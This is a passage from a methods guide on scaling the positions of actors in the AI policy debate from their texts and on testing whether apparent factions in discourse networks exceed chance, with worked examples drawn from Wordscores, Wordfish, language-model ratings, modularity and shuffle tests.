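Wordscores, the method that Laver, Benoit and Garry introduced in 2003, starts from reference texts whose positions the analyst supplies. It scores each word by how often it appears in each reference text, then scores new texts by their words. Nanni, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) set out the steps in *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics*. With *F* for a word's relative frequency in a text and *A* for a reference text's assigned position, they are:

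1. *P*(word, reference) = *F* in that reference text ÷ the sum of *F* over all reference texts.
2. Word score = the sum of *P* × *A* over the reference texts.
3. Text score = the sum of *F* in the new text × word score, over all words that have a score.

Suppose the analyst puts a text against binding rules at −1 and a text in favour at +1:

| Word | *F* in the −1 text | *F* in the +1 text | Calculation | Score |
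|---|---|---|---|---|
| innovation | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 | −0.5 |
| catastrophic | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.20 × (−1) + 0.80 × 1 | +0.6 |

A blog post might argue that talk of catastrophic risk is exaggerated and that binding rules would be a mistake, using "catastrophic" three times and "innovation" once. If these are its only scored words, its score is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = +0.325. The post opposes binding rules, but this score places it on the side that supports them, because Wordscores counts words regardless of what the author says about them. Nanni and colleagues give a similar example with two sentences, one blaming migrants for rising crime and the other saying that migrants commit fewer crimes than locals. A word-counting method gives the two sentences similar scores because they share most of their words.

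The reference texts also determine what the axis measures. Suppose a group that warns of extinction wrote the +1 text, and the analyst replaces it with one by a digital-rights group that wants binding rules just as much but rarely mentions catastrophe. In the new +1 text, "catastrophic" has a frequency of 0.0005, while "innovation" stays at 0.002. The score for "catastrophic" falls from +0.6 to −0.33, and the blog post moves from +0.325 to −0.375 although its text is unchanged. The analyst could label both axes "support for binding rules", but the old one partly measured how much an actor talks about catastrophe.

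It is therefore safer to use several reference texts at each end of the scale, from different kinds of actor but in the same genre and on the same question, and to repeat the scaling with other sets of texts. Words that appear in none of the reference texts don't count, so reference texts from 2023 would miss much of the vocabulary of 2026.

Raw scores also bunch near zero, because both sides use most words about equally often. If the two words in the example made up a tenth of the scored words in the post and the rest scored zero, the post would score 0.03. Analysts usually stretch the scores back to the range of the reference texts, which makes small differences in vocabulary look large.

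### Wordfish: the texts choose the axis

Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch introduced in 2008, needs no reference texts. It treats the number of times that word *j* appears in document *i* as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with an average of λᵢⱼ:

log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ.

- αᵢ allows for the length of the document.
- ψⱼ allows for how common the word is in the whole collection.
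- βⱼ is how strongly the word separates the two ends of the axis, and in which direction.
- θᵢ is the document's position.

The program estimates all four from the word counts alone. If β is 0.8 for "catastrophic", the word will appear about five times as often in a document at θ = +1 as in an equally long one at −1, since *e* to the power of 1.6 is roughly 5.

Nothing in the formula refers to policy, so θ measures whichever difference in vocabulary best accounts for the word counts. In a mixed collection, that may be genre, since legal submissions use "pursuant" and "section" while blog posts use "I" and "think". It can also be topic, if half of the authors write about copyright and half about biological weapons. α removes the effect of length itself, but a forty-page submission also has definitions and citations that a one-page letter lacks, and θ can reflect those differences.

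The axis can also reflect when texts were written. *Database of Parliamentary Speeches in Ireland, 1919-2013* (2017) applied Wordfish to finance ministers' budget speeches from 1922 to 2009 and warned that the policy dimension itself may differ between periods, which would make ministers' positions hard or impossible to compare. In AI policy, where the agenda changes within months, a company could seem to move along the scale just because everyone had started discussing a new topic.

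The direction of the axis is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of β and θ leaves the predictions unchanged. Parschan (2026), in *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, ran 17 scaling methods under many settings and found left and right reversed in about 19% of the Wordfish runs. Fixing one well-understood actor at each end easily corrects this. Finding out what the axis measures takes more work. The analyst should read the words with the largest β in each direction, check whether θ varies with genre, length or date, and rerun the model on texts from a single genre.

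Researchers disagree about whether Wordfish works on the kind of text an AI map would use. In *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, Bunea and Ibenskas (2015) argued that responses to EU consultations fit the method's assumptions poorly. Klüver (2015), who had used such responses to measure lobbying success, defended the approach in *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research*.

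Egerod tested Wordfish on the three financial consultations, which had 45 to 58 responses each, averaging roughly 700 to 1,300 words. With all the documents included, the rank correlation between Wordfish and the hand coding was slightly negative in two consultations and about 0.45 in the third. Egerod then removed documents step by step, until some runs included only one or a few types of organisation. The best runs reached 0.87, 0.70 and just over 0.5, but the average over all 46 runs was 0.28.

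Egerod concludes that Wordfish can do well with many long, similar documents. But Egerod could recognise the good runs only by comparing them with the hand coding. Analysts would therefore need hand codes to know which subset to trust, and those codes would already give them the positions. Removing unusual authors would also defeat much of the purpose of mapping the AI debate.

### Separating the topic from the wording

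Vafa and colleagues' text-based ideal point model tries to stop topic from passing for position. It assumes that authors on opposite sides write about the same topics in different words. In somewhat simplified notation, the expected count of a word in a document is

Σₖ *t*ₖ*b*ₖ exp(*x*ηₖ).

The sum runs over the topics *k*. For each topic, *t*ₖ is how much the document discusses it, *b*ₖ is how often a neutral author would use the word when discussing it, and ηₖ is the word's political slant within it. The author's ideal point is *x*. If ηₖ is zero, the author's position doesn't affect how often they use the word when discussing that topic. If *x* and ηₖ have the same sign, the author uses it more often than a neutral author would.

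In the model's results for US Senate speeches on guns, the word "gun" was close to neutral, while "background checks" moved a senator toward one end of the scale and "constitutional rights" toward the other. Speaking about guns often would therefore not move a senator along the scale by itself. The model separated senators largely by party without using party labels or votes, and its ideal points were closer than Wordfish's to those estimated from votes.

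This would help with the blog post about exaggerated risk. The model could attribute "catastrophic" to the topic and place the author by words such as "speculative" or "hype", if enough sceptics had written about catastrophe for it to learn the words they use. If only safety groups discuss biological weapons, the model has no opposing vocabulary to compare with theirs and cannot separate topic from position. It also gives each author one ideal point for all topics, so it would handle actor E no better than any other method. And because it still relies on word counts, it needs far more text per author than one letter and two blog posts.

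### Asking a language model for ratings

A language model can correctly interpret sentences that word-counting methods get wrong. Le Mens and Gallego (2025) introduced a simple procedure called asking and averaging, in which the model answers a narrow question about each small piece of text and the analyst averages the answers.

*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) scored 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election on environmental protection and on climate change. For each subject, three language models from different companies rated every sentence's support from 0 to 5 and its salience from 0 to 10, leaving support blank if the sentence was about something else. A manifesto's position was the average support across the sentences that had a support rating. Its salience was the average across all sentences, with irrelevant ones counted as zero. This method measures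 position separately from salience, as a map of the AI debate should.

For the 25 parties that could be compared with an expert survey, the models' ranking agreed strongly with the experts', but the models rated the parties as greener than the experts did. Corti and Siraj attribute this gap to the difference between what manifestos promise and what parties do. The scale may also contribute, because it has no separate neutral midpoint and a zero can mean either neutrality or opposition. The order of the parties is therefore easier to trust than their exact scores.

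Averaging gives every relevant sentence the same weight, which suits a manifesto better than a lobbying letter. In Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047, the sentence withholding support from the bill as written mattered more than any single sentence explaining an amendment, but it would have little effect on an average over sentences. For short documents, it is better to rate the whole passage on one question.

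Models also tend to favour particular numbers when they rate texts. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate texts from 1 to 9 and found that the ratings clustered on a few values. One model gave most of the campaign advertisements in a test either a 1 or an 8, while human judgements had spread them along the scale. On a map of actors, this kind of clustering would make evenly spread actors look like two camps with an empty middle.

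The remedy is to use the probability that the model assigns to each possible rating:

score = Σ *n* × *P*(*n*) ÷ Σ *P*(*n*),

where *n* runs from 1 to 9. Suppose a model gives one text a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. It would answer 6 for both, but the weighted scores are 6.4 and 5.2. This helps less when the model is almost certain of its favourite number. Commercial services may also withhold the probabilities. For more than 90% of texts, OpenAI's GPT-4o didn't return all nine, so the method works best with models that analysts can run themselves.

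### Comparing texts in pairs

Instead of asking for a number, the analyst can ask which of two texts supports licensing more strongly. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such answers into scores:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) ÷ (exp(*z*ᵢ) + exp(*z*ⱼ)),

where *z* is a text's position. If text *i* wins three comparisons out of four against text *j*, their positions differ by log 3, or about 1.1. The model may prefer whichever text comes first, so it should see each pair in both orders. Forty texts make 780 pairs, or 1,560 questions, although a well-connected sample of the pairs will do.

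Human coders are usually more reliable when they compare texts than when they rate them one at a time. Licht and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models, using three sets of texts that people had compared in pairs: survey answers expressing fear of immigration, negative campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Pairwise comparison beat plain ratings, but probability-weighted ratings did at least as well. The table gives rank correlations with the human scores. The first two rows are for the large model Qwen-2.5-72B, with five examples in the prompt.

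| Method | Fear | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Probability-weighted rating | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Small model trained on 2,000 human comparisons | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

These models are old, and emotion and rhetoric aren't policy positions. Still, grandstanding is the hardest of the three to define and had the lowest scores under every method, which suggests that an axis as vague as "pro-safety" may also score poorly. A good rank correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate distances, which an analyst needs in order to say that two camps are far apart. Llama-3.3-70B ranked the advertisements about as well as the other leading models, but its scores bunched near the ends of the scale and its errors were larger.

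### When the model already knows the actor

A language model can place a well-known actor on a scale from its name alone. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, took all 7,503 pairs of 123 US federal agencies and asked three models which agency in each pair people perceive as more liberal. Wu then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with those from a 2014 survey of federal executives.

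Wu wanted to recover the agencies' reputations and succeeded. For anyone scaling texts, however, the result means that a score may reflect the author's reputation instead of the text. Comparing the scores with an expert survey won't reveal this problem, because the experts know the reputation too. Corti and Siraj put a header with the party's name before each batch of sentences and instructed the models not to infer positions from it. The models' agreement with the experts may therefore partly reflect prior knowledge, and Corti and Siraj plan to repeat the scoring without the header.

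To see how much the name contributes, the analyst can have the model score each actor three times: from the name alone, from the masked text alone, and from the text with the name. Suppose a company scores −0.8 on licensing by name, +0.4 by masked text and −0.5 when the model sees both. If the combined score is a weighted average of the other two, the name has a weight of *w* in

−0.5 = −0.8*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*),

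which gives *w* = 0.75. Three quarters of the score would come from what the model already believed.

A strong prior also makes scores hard to compare, because a little-known trade body would be scored on its text and a famous company on its past. The scores on the map should therefore come from masked texts.

### Scaling coded positions

An analyst who has already coded statements for and against a measure can turn the counts into a score by arithmetic, but the formula matters. Manifesto researchers often divide the difference between the two sides by all statements, including those about something else. Egerod used the logarithm of (statements for one side + 0.5) ÷ (statements for the other + 0.5). A third option is to divide the difference by the number of statements that take a side:

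| Statements | Difference ÷ all | Log ratio | Difference ÷ those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 3 for, 0 against, 7 other | 0.30 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Q: 30 for, 0 against, 70 other | 0.30 | 4.11 | 1.00 |
| R: 30 for, 10 against, 0 other | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.50 |

R is the strongest supporter by one formula and the weakest by the other two. Dividing by all statements mixes position with salience. The log ratio puts Q far beyond P only because Q wrote ten times as much. Dividing by the statements that take a side avoids both problems, but it can't distinguish an actor with one clear statement from one with thirty, so the map should show the number of statements beside the score.

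Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, used the first formula to test automatic methods on party manifestos. They trained models on 1,005 manifestos from 2000 to 2018 and tested them on 147 from 2019 to 2023, on an economic left-right scale and a cultural one running from liberal to traditional. These are the rank correlations with scores from hand coding:

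| Method | Economic scale | Cultural scale |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to classify sentences | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Small model trained to score long chunks of text | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Untrained 7-billion-parameter language model, simple prompt | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The last row is weak evidence about today's best models, since Golub and Padó tried only one small model and didn't tune the prompt. The trained classifier misclassified over 30% of the sentences that took a side, yet ranked whole manifestos well because many of the errors cancelled out. The test manifestos had about 1,100 sentences each. In a letter with 40 sentences, random error would be about five times as large. The predicted scores were also too close to zero, so they understated the distance between parties.

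Burnham (2023), in *Semantic Scaling*, takes the coded positions further. A language model codes the stance of each passage, and an item-response model, of the kind that testing companies use to score exams, then estimates where each author stands:

*x*ᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢⱼ), with *p*ᵢⱼ = logit⁻¹(δⱼ + αⱼθᵢ).

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the number of passages in which actor *i* takes stance *j*, such as support for licensing, and *y*ᵢ is the actor's total number of passages. δⱼ measures how common the stance is, αⱼ measures how sharply it separates the two ends of the scale, and θᵢ is the actor's ideal point. The function logit⁻¹(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Support for a measure and opposition to it count as two separate stances.

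Because *y*ᵢ counts all of an actor's passages, how often the actor mentions a topic affects its ideal point. Suppose two groups oppose licensing whenever they mention it, one in 2 of its 20 passages and the other in 10 of 20. The model uses rates of 10% and 50%. A map of positions should use an alternative Burnham mentions, which replaces *y*ᵢ with the number of passages on that topic and so makes both rates 100%.

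If the data hold one position per actor and question, the formula becomes simpler still, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the actor supports the measure. With δ = −0.5 and α = 1.5 for licensing, an actor at +1 has a 73% chance of supporting it, and an actor at −1 has a 12% chance. A measure with an estimated α near zero doesn't belong on the scale. This could happen with federal preemption, for example if actors want it for opposite reasons.

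Burnham tested Semantic Scaling on tweets and newsletters by 433 members of the US Congress. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with a standard measure based on votes. In a separate test, Burnham compared Semantic Scaling with a measure based on whom Twitter users follow. A research assistant read the tweets of the 100 users on whom the two measures disagreed most. The assistant's judgements had a correlation of 0.75 with Semantic Scaling and 0.18 with the measure based on follows.

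The choice of questions still determines what the axis measures. When Burnham combined policy stances with attitudes to parties and their leaders, a group of very progressive Democrats scored as more moderate than most people would expect, because they often criticised their own party's leaders. A scale for the AI debate would go wrong in the same way if it counted criticism of Anthropic as support for strict rules.

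### How much the settings matter

Parschan's test covered 17 methods and about 4.25 million left-right estimates, using manifestos, speeches and tweets from Germany and the United States. For each method, Parschan calculated the share of the remaining variation that arose because a change of settings moved all parties in the same direction. This share was below 10% for 13 of the methods. It was zero for Wordscores and Wordfish and 9% for asking and averaging, but 28% for Semantic Scaling and 34% for the text-based ideal point model.

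These figures don't measure accuracy or show whether parties swapped places, which would matter more on a map. Parschan shows how large such changes can be by keeping the texts and program the same and varying the two short lists of seed words from which Latent Semantic Scaling builds its axis. The method placed the far-right AfD at the far right when the seed words were the German words for "left" and "right", but at the far left when they were chosen in another published way. With two further lists, it placed nearly all parties close to the centre.

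For Semantic Scaling, changing the language model that coded the stances could also reorder the parties and move the AfD to the opposite end of the scale. This seems to be a weakness of the small models tested rather than of the item-response formula, and an analyst can avoid it by checking the codes by hand before scaling them. For the text-based ideal point model, the number of topics was the setting that mattered most, but changing it left the order of the German parties largely intact.

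### What suits short, uneven texts

Most actors in the AI debate have left a few short texts in different genres, which is close to the worst case for methods based on word counts. Wordfish and the text-based ideal point model are better suited to large, uniform collections, such as thousands of comments on the same proposed rule. For an ordinary map, the best choice is to code positions on named measures from masked passages and then fit an item-response model to the codes. A reader can trace every score to particular answers and the sentences behind them. Probability-weighted ratings of the same passages are a good check, since they don't depend on the five answer categories.

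Even this method can't get much precision out of six questions. Suppose ideal points have a standard deviation of 1 and every question separates actors as well as licensing does in the example, with α = 1.5. The best possible 95% margins of error are then roughly:

| Questions on which the actor has a position | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 0 | ± 2.0 |
| 2 | ± 1.3 |
| 6 | ± 0.9 |
| 20 | ± 0.6 |

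About two thirds of the actors lie between −1 and +1, so six answers are enough to separate the two ends of the debate but not to rank the actors in between. The top row can mislead because the model places an actor with no evidence at the average, zero, and moves an actor with only one or two answers most of the way there. A silent company would therefore look moderate. The analyst should leave out actors with fewer than, say, four coded positions and plot the rest with their margins of error.

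### Several scales, or none

A single scale is worth publishing if it predicts the coded answers much better than guessing that every actor gives the most common answer to each question. Suppose this guess gets 128 of 160 answers right. If the scale gets 148 right, it removes 20 of the 32 errors. If it gets 134 right, it removes only six, and some of that improvement is automatic because the program ordered the actors to fit these same answers.

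The analyst should report several scales when groups of questions put the actors in different orders. In Golub and Padó's data, parties' economic and cultural positions correlated at only 0.48, so a party's position on one scale poorly predicted its position on the other. In the AI debate, the order of actors on how strictly to bind developers might similarly differ from their order on whether Washington or the states should do it. Each scale needs several questions. If only one question concerns preemption, its yes and no answers should go in a separate column.

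Sometimes it is better not to place actors on a scale. If most actors have taken a position on only one or two measures, if many of them combine positions as E does, or if the order changes whenever the analyst drops a question, a scale would show distances between actors that the texts don't support. A table of actors and questions, with missing positions left blank, gives readers more reliable information in about the same space.

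## Testing whether the factions are in the data

Analysts usually run a grouping algorithm on the network they have built and colour the actors by group. Most of these algorithms return groups for almost any network, including one whose ties are random. The groups are therefore not evidence of factions until the analyst has shown that the same procedure gives a different result on data without factions.

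### How modularity divides a network

The most popular algorithms look for the division with the highest modularity, a score that compares the links inside groups with what chance would produce:

*Q* = Σᵢ [*e*ᵢ/*m* − (*d*ᵢ/2*m*)²].

Here *m* is the total weight of the links in the network and *e*ᵢ is the weight inside group *i*. To get *d*ᵢ, the analyst adds up each group member's links, so a link between two members counts twice. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group if every actor kept its number of links but chose its partners at random.

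The congruence network of the four invented actors has a total weight of 7: 3 between A and B, 2 between C and D, and 1 each for A–C and B–C. If A and B form one group and C and D the other, then

*Q* = 3/7 − (8/14)² + 2/7 − (6/14)² = 0.20.

Putting all four in a single group scores 0, as it would in any network, because every link is inside the group and would also be there by chance. The algorithm therefore reports a single group only if it can't find a division that scores above 0. There are about 550 billion ways to split forty actors into two groups, and some of them will nearly always score above 0 by chance.

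Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed in 2004 how large this luck can be. They considered a network of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link, whatever the nodes are. A random group of about 29 nodes would contain about 8 links. Yet one can typically find a way to divide the network into seven groups of that size with about 36 links in each. Their approximate formula for the best modularity of a random network is

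*Q* ≈ (1 − 2/√*S*)(2/*k*)^(2/3),

where *S* is the number of nodes and *k* is the average number of links per node. For forty actors with ten random links each, it gives 0.23, slightly more than the score of the four-actor network. With four links each, it gives 0.43. A sparse network can thus look more divided than a dense one simply because it has fewer links.

*Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025) reports the same problem in simulations. Modularity optimisation found at least two groups in every network of ten or more nodes, and in the randomised versions of those networks.

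### Near-ties and swallowed factions

Even if a network contains groups, the highest-scoring division may be only one of many that score almost as well. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, calculated that merging two groups that should be separate lowers modularity by at most 2/*k*² in a network of *k* equally dense groups, or 0.005 if there are twenty. There are also at least 2^(*k*−1) ways to combine neighbouring groups, more than half a million for twenty groups. In three real networks of chemical reactions in cells, Good and colleagues found that high-scoring divisions could differ in the sizes of the groups and in which nodes belonged to the largest ones.

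A map of the AI debate has fewer groups, so this problem should be milder. If there are four sharply separated camps, wrongly merging two of them can lower the score by as much as 0.125, which an algorithm will easily detect. But the drop shrinks as the number of agreements between the two camps grows, and moving an actor with ties to both from one to the other often barely changes the score. The analyst should run the algorithm several hundred times from different starting points, keep every division that scores within, say, 0.01 of the best, and mark the actors whose group changes.

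Modularity can also hide small factions. Merging two factions raises modularity whenever the weight of the links between them exceeds *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/2*m*, where *d* is the sum of the link weights of a faction's members and *m* is the total weight of the network. If *m* is 1,000 and *d* is 30 for each faction, the weight expected by chance is 900/2,000 = 0.45, so a single shared position is enough to merge them. Three digital-rights groups that agree on everything could be absorbed into a larger camp this way.

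Comparing modularity scores across maps is also unreliable. Good and colleagues showed that the highest possible score depends on the size of the network and the number of groups in it. A rise from 0.31 in 2025 to 0.38 in 2026 may mean that the debate became more divided, or only that the later network has more actors.

### Methods that can return one group

Peixoto (2021) distinguishes descriptive methods such as modularity, which look for a pattern in the network, from inferential methods, which identify what process could have produced the network. Peixoto advises against using descriptive methods to answer inferential questions, and whether a debate has factions is an inferential question.

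The usual inferential method is the stochastic block model, in which the chance of a link between two actors depends only on their groups. The algorithm looks for the grouping that gives the shortest complete description of the data, measured in bits. Adding groups makes the links easier to describe, but the description must also include each actor's group. If no division into groups shortens the total description, the algorithm returns one group.

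A simplified calculation shows how this works for forty actors and 200 links. Without groups, it takes about 636 bits to specify which pairs are linked. With two groups of twenty, it takes about 45 bits to state the membership and the number of links inside the groups, plus whatever the links themselves then require:

| Links inside the two groups | Modularity | Bits without groups | Bits with two groups | Shorter description |
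|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 of 200 | 0.15 | 636 | 656 | One group |
| 160 of 200 | 0.30 | 636 | 597 | Two groups |

Two groups give higher modularity in both rows. They give a shorter description only in the bottom row, where the modularity exceeds the 0.23 that Guimerà and colleagues' formula predicts for a random network of this size.

In Peixoto's earlier *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017), forcing the model of a political network to use two groups splits the "center" nodes between left and right. The result is neater but doesn't describe the data any better. The best model had three overlapping groups, although the differences were too small to rule out the alternatives firmly. An analyst who tells the algorithm to find two camps in the AI debate will likewise get two, with universities and standards bodies split between them.

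Analysts should apply the block model to the table of actors and concepts rather than to the network of agreements. When ten actors support the same concept, the agreement network gains 45 links, one for each pair. A model that treats those links as independent may detect a faction where there is only one popular idea. No method is right for every network. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compared many methods and found that most tend to detect too much structure or too little.

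### Comparing the map with shuffled data

*Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) tested eight scores that researchers use to measure how polarised a network is. For each score, an algorithm first splits the network into two groups, and the score then measures how separate they are. Salloum and colleagues scored 203 Twitter networks, mostly from Finnish politics. They then randomised each network while keeping every user's number of links, and split and scored it again.

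All eight scores could be high without any real division. One of them, random walk controversy, measures how likely a person following links at random is to stay on the same side. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no polarisation. A network about a British election debate scored 0.57, and its randomised versions averaged 0.27. A network about Finland's law on transgender people scored 0.68, but its randomised versions averaged 0.74, so the high score was no evidence of polarisation. Small networks with few links tended to score highest after randomisation, which is a problem for maps of forty organisations.

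The correction is to subtract the average score of the randomised networks:

corrected score = observed score − average randomised score.

Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the randomised scores also accounts for how much those scores vary. Salloum and colleagues checked the correction against labels that researchers assigned after reading samples of the tweets. The correction improved every score's ability to tell polarised networks from others, by 38% to 220%, and mattered more than the choice of score. The labels depend on the researchers' judgement, and the researchers also counted every network with "election" in a hashtag as polarised, so the improvement shows closer agreement between two imperfect measures.

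For a discourse network, it is better to shuffle the coded positions than the links, since the links all come from the positions. The test has five steps:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real data and record the score of the best division.
2. For each concept, collect the answers of the actors who addressed it and deal them out again at random among the same actors. Every actor then addresses as many concepts as before, and every concept keeps its numbers of supporters and opponents. If an actor repeated a position, the repetitions move together.
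3. Rebuild the network and run the grouping algorithm again from the start. Keeping the old groups would compare the best of billions of divisions with a single arbitrary one, and almost any map would pass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Report the real score, the average shuffled score, and the share of shuffled networks that scored at least as high as the real one.

The example with four invented actors is small enough to work out completely. A division's score is the sum of congruence minus conflict over pairs of actors in the same group, minus the same sum over pairs in different groups. Separating A and B from C and D gives 4 − (−9) = 13, the highest score of any division. The answers can be redistributed among the actors in 288 ways. Across these, the best division scores 8.1 on average, and it scores 13 in 64 cases, or 22%. The apparent split into two pairs is therefore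 quite likely to arise by chance.

No shuffle of this table can score more than 13, so the test could never have given a result below 22%. Four actors are too few to show a faction, however strongly they agree. Before running the test on a real map, the analyst should create artificial data with the same number of actors and positions and a known division, and check how often the test detects that division. If it does so only a third of the time, failing to find factions in the real map is weak evidence that there are none.

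The shuffle keeps fixed which concepts each actor addresses. If it changed these too, a debate in which safety groups discuss only catastrophes and rights groups discuss only surveillance could pass the test without a single disagreement.

Passing the test shows that the actors' answers are related, but not that the map groups the actors correctly. Peixoto warns that a network's score can be significant even when its division into groups is not. For example, six companies that coordinate their lobbying might lift a forty-actor network's score above chance even if the algorithm sorts the other thirty-four arbitrarily.

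Actors' answers can also be related without forming groups. If actors are spread evenly along a scale from no regulation to strict control, neighbours will agree more than actors at opposite ends, and the network will look much more divided than the shuffled ones. The algorithm then has to split the scale somewhere, and the two actors on either side of the split may hardly differ. To check for this, the analyst can fit a one-dimensional scale to the positions, simulate new answers from it, and group those. If the simulated data look as divided as the real data, the evidence supports a scale but not separate camps.

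### When the labels come before the measurement

Some studies assign actors to groups first and then measure how separate the groups are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, does this for researchers rather than policy positions. It is the largest attempt to measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, and it shows how much of a result can come from the labelling rule.

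Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept papers that matched at least one keyword, and had a language model remove those whose main contribution was in neither field. For each of the remaining 6,442 papers, they divided the number of safety matches by the total number of matches. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety (45% of papers), one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics (46%), and the rest as mixed (9%). They labeled each author by the same calculation over all of that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

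In the network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same category. Shuffling the researchers' category labels gave significantly lower figures. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the divide is "not merely rhetorical but structural".

The labelling rule guarantees part of this result. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would count towards both of their labels, and at least one of them would no longer be pure. The two types can therefore never be co-authors. With the mixed authors removed, 100% of the remaining collaborations would be within one field, however researchers chose their collaborators. The shuffled networks don't have this restriction, because shuffling assigns labels without regard to each author's papers.

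The effect appears even when there is no real divide. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is labeled safety or ethics, and each author has two papers. A quarter of authors will be pure safety, a quarter pure ethics and half mixed. Two co-authors who share one paper will be in the same category 50% of the time, compared with 37.5% after shuffling the authors' labels. The test would show a 12.5-point gap that looks like evidence of separate communities, even though the labels were random.

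The actual separation is probably larger than this. The published 83.1% is well above 50%, and the real proportions of pure authors match the coin-toss figures even though some authors have many papers and so are much less likely to be pure by luck. Shuffling the papers' labels and recalculating the authors' labels would show how much separation remains.

Other results look weaker once one compares them with the right baseline. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which suggests that contact depends on a few people. With shuffled labels, the figure is 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration is a property of the co-author network and has little to do with safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors a chain of up to five collaborations connects:

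| Pair | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Safety and safety | 23.6% |
| Safety and ethics | 16.9% |
| Ethics and ethics | 15.0% |

The paper compares the 16.9% with the average of the other two figures, 19.3%, and finds a gap. But ethics researchers were easier to connect to safety researchers than to one another, so the figures fit a loosely connected ethics field at least as well as they fit a divide between two tightly connected communities.

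The result also depends on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified papers from an overlapping set of conferences using different language models and a narrower definition of safety, which covers the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable systems. They classified 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27.3% of their safety papers as safety. Another 31.0% of the safety papers became work on reliability, and 32.1% became general machine learning. Neither definition is wrong, but many of the "safety researchers" in the co-author network may work on making ordinary models robust, so their distance from ethics researchers is weak evidence about people who worry about extinction.

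### Thirty-six maps instead of one

The shuffle test takes the analyst's own choices as given. To see whether a camp depends on them, the analyst has to make the map in several ways. Four choices are enough for an example:

- **Codebook:** six separate questions, or the same questions merged into three.
- **Period:** the 6, 12 or 24 months before the same date.
- **Normalisation:** dividing each link by the average number of concepts the two actors address, or by the number they both address.
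- **Algorithm:** modularity, a block model, or hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two most similar groups.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 maps. The three periods all end on the same date because separate maps of 2024, 2025 and 2026 could legitimately differ if actors changed their minds.

Thirty-six drawings are hard to compare, so the analyst should report how often each pair of actors ends up in the same group. These are invented results:

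| Pair | Together in all 36 maps | With six questions (18 maps) | With three questions (18 maps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI companies | 34 (94%) | 17 | 17 |
| An AI company and a university | 5 (14%) | 3 | 2 |
| A safety group and a digital-rights group | 19 (53%) | 2 | 17 |

The breakdown shows that agreement between the last pair depends almost entirely on the codebook, although the total alone suggests a borderline case. Both groups want binding rules for developers, so they agree when the analyst merges licensing and liability into one question, but they disagree when the questions are separate because one wants licences and the other wants liability. Reporting both results is more useful than arguing about whether the two organisations are in the same camp.

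The percentages need a baseline, because if every map had two groups of equal size, two unrelated actors would still be in the same group about half the time. Running the same 36 procedures on shuffled data provides that baseline. The analyst should also count maps with only one group separately. If the block model found no division in any of its 12 maps, every pair would start with a score of 12 out of 36, and a finding of no factions would look like widespread agreement. Actors that said nothing in the shortest period are missing from that period's maps, so their percentages need a smaller denominator.

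The 94% is also not the probability that two companies belong together, because all 36 maps use the same coded texts and share any mistakes in them. Peixoto points out that repeated runs can agree on groups in a random network, and that a majority of algorithms can be wrong. Taking a consensus can also remove too many groups. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit* describes a method that combines many high-modularity divisions to avoid spurious groups, but the method tends to find far fewer groups than the data support.

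The main objection to this approach is that poor versions of the analysis can hide a real division. A 24-month window may average out a split that opened last spring, and a merged codebook may remove the question on which the camps disagree. If only six of the 36 procedures can detect the division, a real faction will appear in 17% of the maps. Egerod's tests of Wordfish show that this can happen, since the best runs matched the hand coding closely but the average over all runs was poor.

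The objection is right that not every conceivable version should count equally, but it doesn't justify going back to one favourite map. An analyst who can discard versions after seeing their results can discard the ones that don't show the expected camps. Instead, before looking at the real results, the analyst can plant a known division in artificial data and drop any procedure that fails to recover it. Each remaining version should be one the analyst would have been willing to publish alone. Reporting the results separately for each analytic choice, as in the table, also lets a reader who thinks the merged codebook is a mistake ignore those columns.

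### Carrying coding error into the map

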